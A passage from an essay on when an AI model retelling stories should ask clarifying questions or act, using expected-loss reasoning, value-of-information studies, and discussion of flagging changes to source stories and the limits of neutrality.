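Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has misunderstood which version the father means, and it takes him a minute to read and answer a question. If a wrong draft would waste 20 minutes, the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, so the model should ask. If a wrong draft would waste only 2 minutes, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes, and the model should go ahead. The expected loss equals the minute spent on the question when a wrong draft would waste 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If a wrong draft would waste 20 minutes, a one-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake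 is above 5%.

This assumes that the answer clears up the doubt. If it does only half the time, the expected saving falls from 6 minutes to 3, which is still enough to justify asking. A shorter question, such as "Andersen or Disney?", takes about ten seconds, so it is worth asking even before the two-minute draft.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) gives a fuller version of this rule. For each question it might ask, the model estimates how good its best action would be after each possible answer, averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts how good its best action would be now. The difference is the *value of information*. The model asks the best question if that question's value outweighs the burden on the user, and otherwise acts. The rule in minutes is a special case in which an answer always removes the doubt. On guessing games, medical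 diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses a related measure, expected regret, to model when people ask questions and when they act without asking.

How much time a wrong draft wastes depends on how easily the user can correct it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) account for this in the method they describe in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. When simulated users could easily correct an answer, the method often acted first and asked fewer questions. In a test with household cooking tasks, it satisfied about as many preferences as a system that always asked, with about an eleventh of the questions. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way. They tended to ask less when set to reason for longer, apparently because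 they spent the extra effort improving an answer to the question as they had understood it.

For stories, showing a quick draft is often better than asking a question. Before taking 20 minutes to produce an animated mermaid, a model could show the father three sentences about how the story ends. He will know whether he likes that ending, even if he doesn't know whether he wants "a thematically faithful resolution".

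The best evidence from real people comes from a study of picture generation. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model by hiding details of a picture's description, letting the model question a simulated user, and rewarding it for the details it recovered. When allowed one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained one 28%. In a test with 76 people, each tried to recreate six photographs by writing a prompt and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90 and finished in 7.3 minutes instead of 8.9, and their pictures were closer to the photographs. Its questions were longer, so people read and wrote more words overall.

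The participants could see the photograph throughout and still left out things that mattered. A father asking for a bedtime story has no finished version to look at and may be happy to let the model decide, so the study can't show how much questions would help him. It does suggest that choosing the right question matters more than asking many. His answer about the ending would change half the story, but the colour of the mermaid's tail can wait until the child brings it up.

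OpenAI (2025) similarly advises that models acting on a user's behalf should consider which actions depend on an assumption about what the user wants, and ask where appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. Writing a story is rarely as hard to undo as deleting files, though posting one publicly may be.

Counting only the reader's time leaves out anyone who isn't in the conversation, including the serial's author. The next chapter takes seconds to redo, and the author's unhappiness takes none of the reader's time, so by this calculation the model should write it at once. Asking the reader "Which ending would you like?" wouldn't protect the author either. Her interests have to be considered before the calculation, as a limit or a reason to hold back.

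The calculation also misses mistakes that nobody notices. If the father has never read Andersen and the model leaves out the soul without saying so, he loses no minutes. A model that learned only from complaints and corrections would treat the omission as a success. So the procedure has the model state departures that matter even when the user seems content.

### Does a note spoil the story?

Many people read fiction partly to be surprised, and a note listing every change could ruin the surprise. A retelling of *Atonement* that opened with "In the original, the lovers never meet again" would spoil both the novel and the retelling.

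Telling readers what a model changed in a story is mostly a matter of where to put the note. Historical novelists often explain at the back of the book what they invented, and few readers seem to mind. A model can do the same, or write "The ending differs from the book's; ask if you want to know how." For a child's story, the note can go to the parent, separate from the text to be read aloud. In a long role-play, one line at the start is enough, because a villain who keeps stopping to cite sources is less convincing.

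The notes also have to be few. If the model lists forty small changes, the father will skip the list and miss the one about the witch's knife. A reasonable test for including a change is whether someone who mistook the new version for the original would be wrong about something they'd care about. By that test, the model should mention the knife but not a different number of oysters.

### Is any of this neutral?

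Someone could object that a procedure like this only hides the company's preferences behind a list of steps, since somebody has to decide which limits are firm, which departures matter and which readings are reasonable enough to mention. Sorensen and colleagues concede that pluralism may never be completely neutral. They also warn that a badly drawn range of views can give a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one, and that steering a model towards a broad group can stereotype its members. A model asked for "the Greek view" of Nolan's Helen would face this second problem, because Chaniotis and Nikolaidou-Kyrianidou made different complaints.

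There is some evidence that models that cover more views can look less neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier study of political slant and found that people had tended to judge the models that represented more views as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41). This evidence is weak because the two studies shared only seven models and 15 questions. But the link is plausible, because a bland answer that leaves out every minority opinion offends few people. An adaptation could likewise avoid offence by leaving out Helen's looks and tricks and giving her little to say.

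The objection is correct, and a company should admit it. Still, the procedure can let people see and change the choices, unlike a hidden default. A believer for whom only one *Ramayana* is sacred may dislike hearing from a model that there are others, and to that extent the procedure favors Ramanujan's view over hers. The model can at least write the telling she asks for without arguing, and mention the others only if someone asks how many there are.
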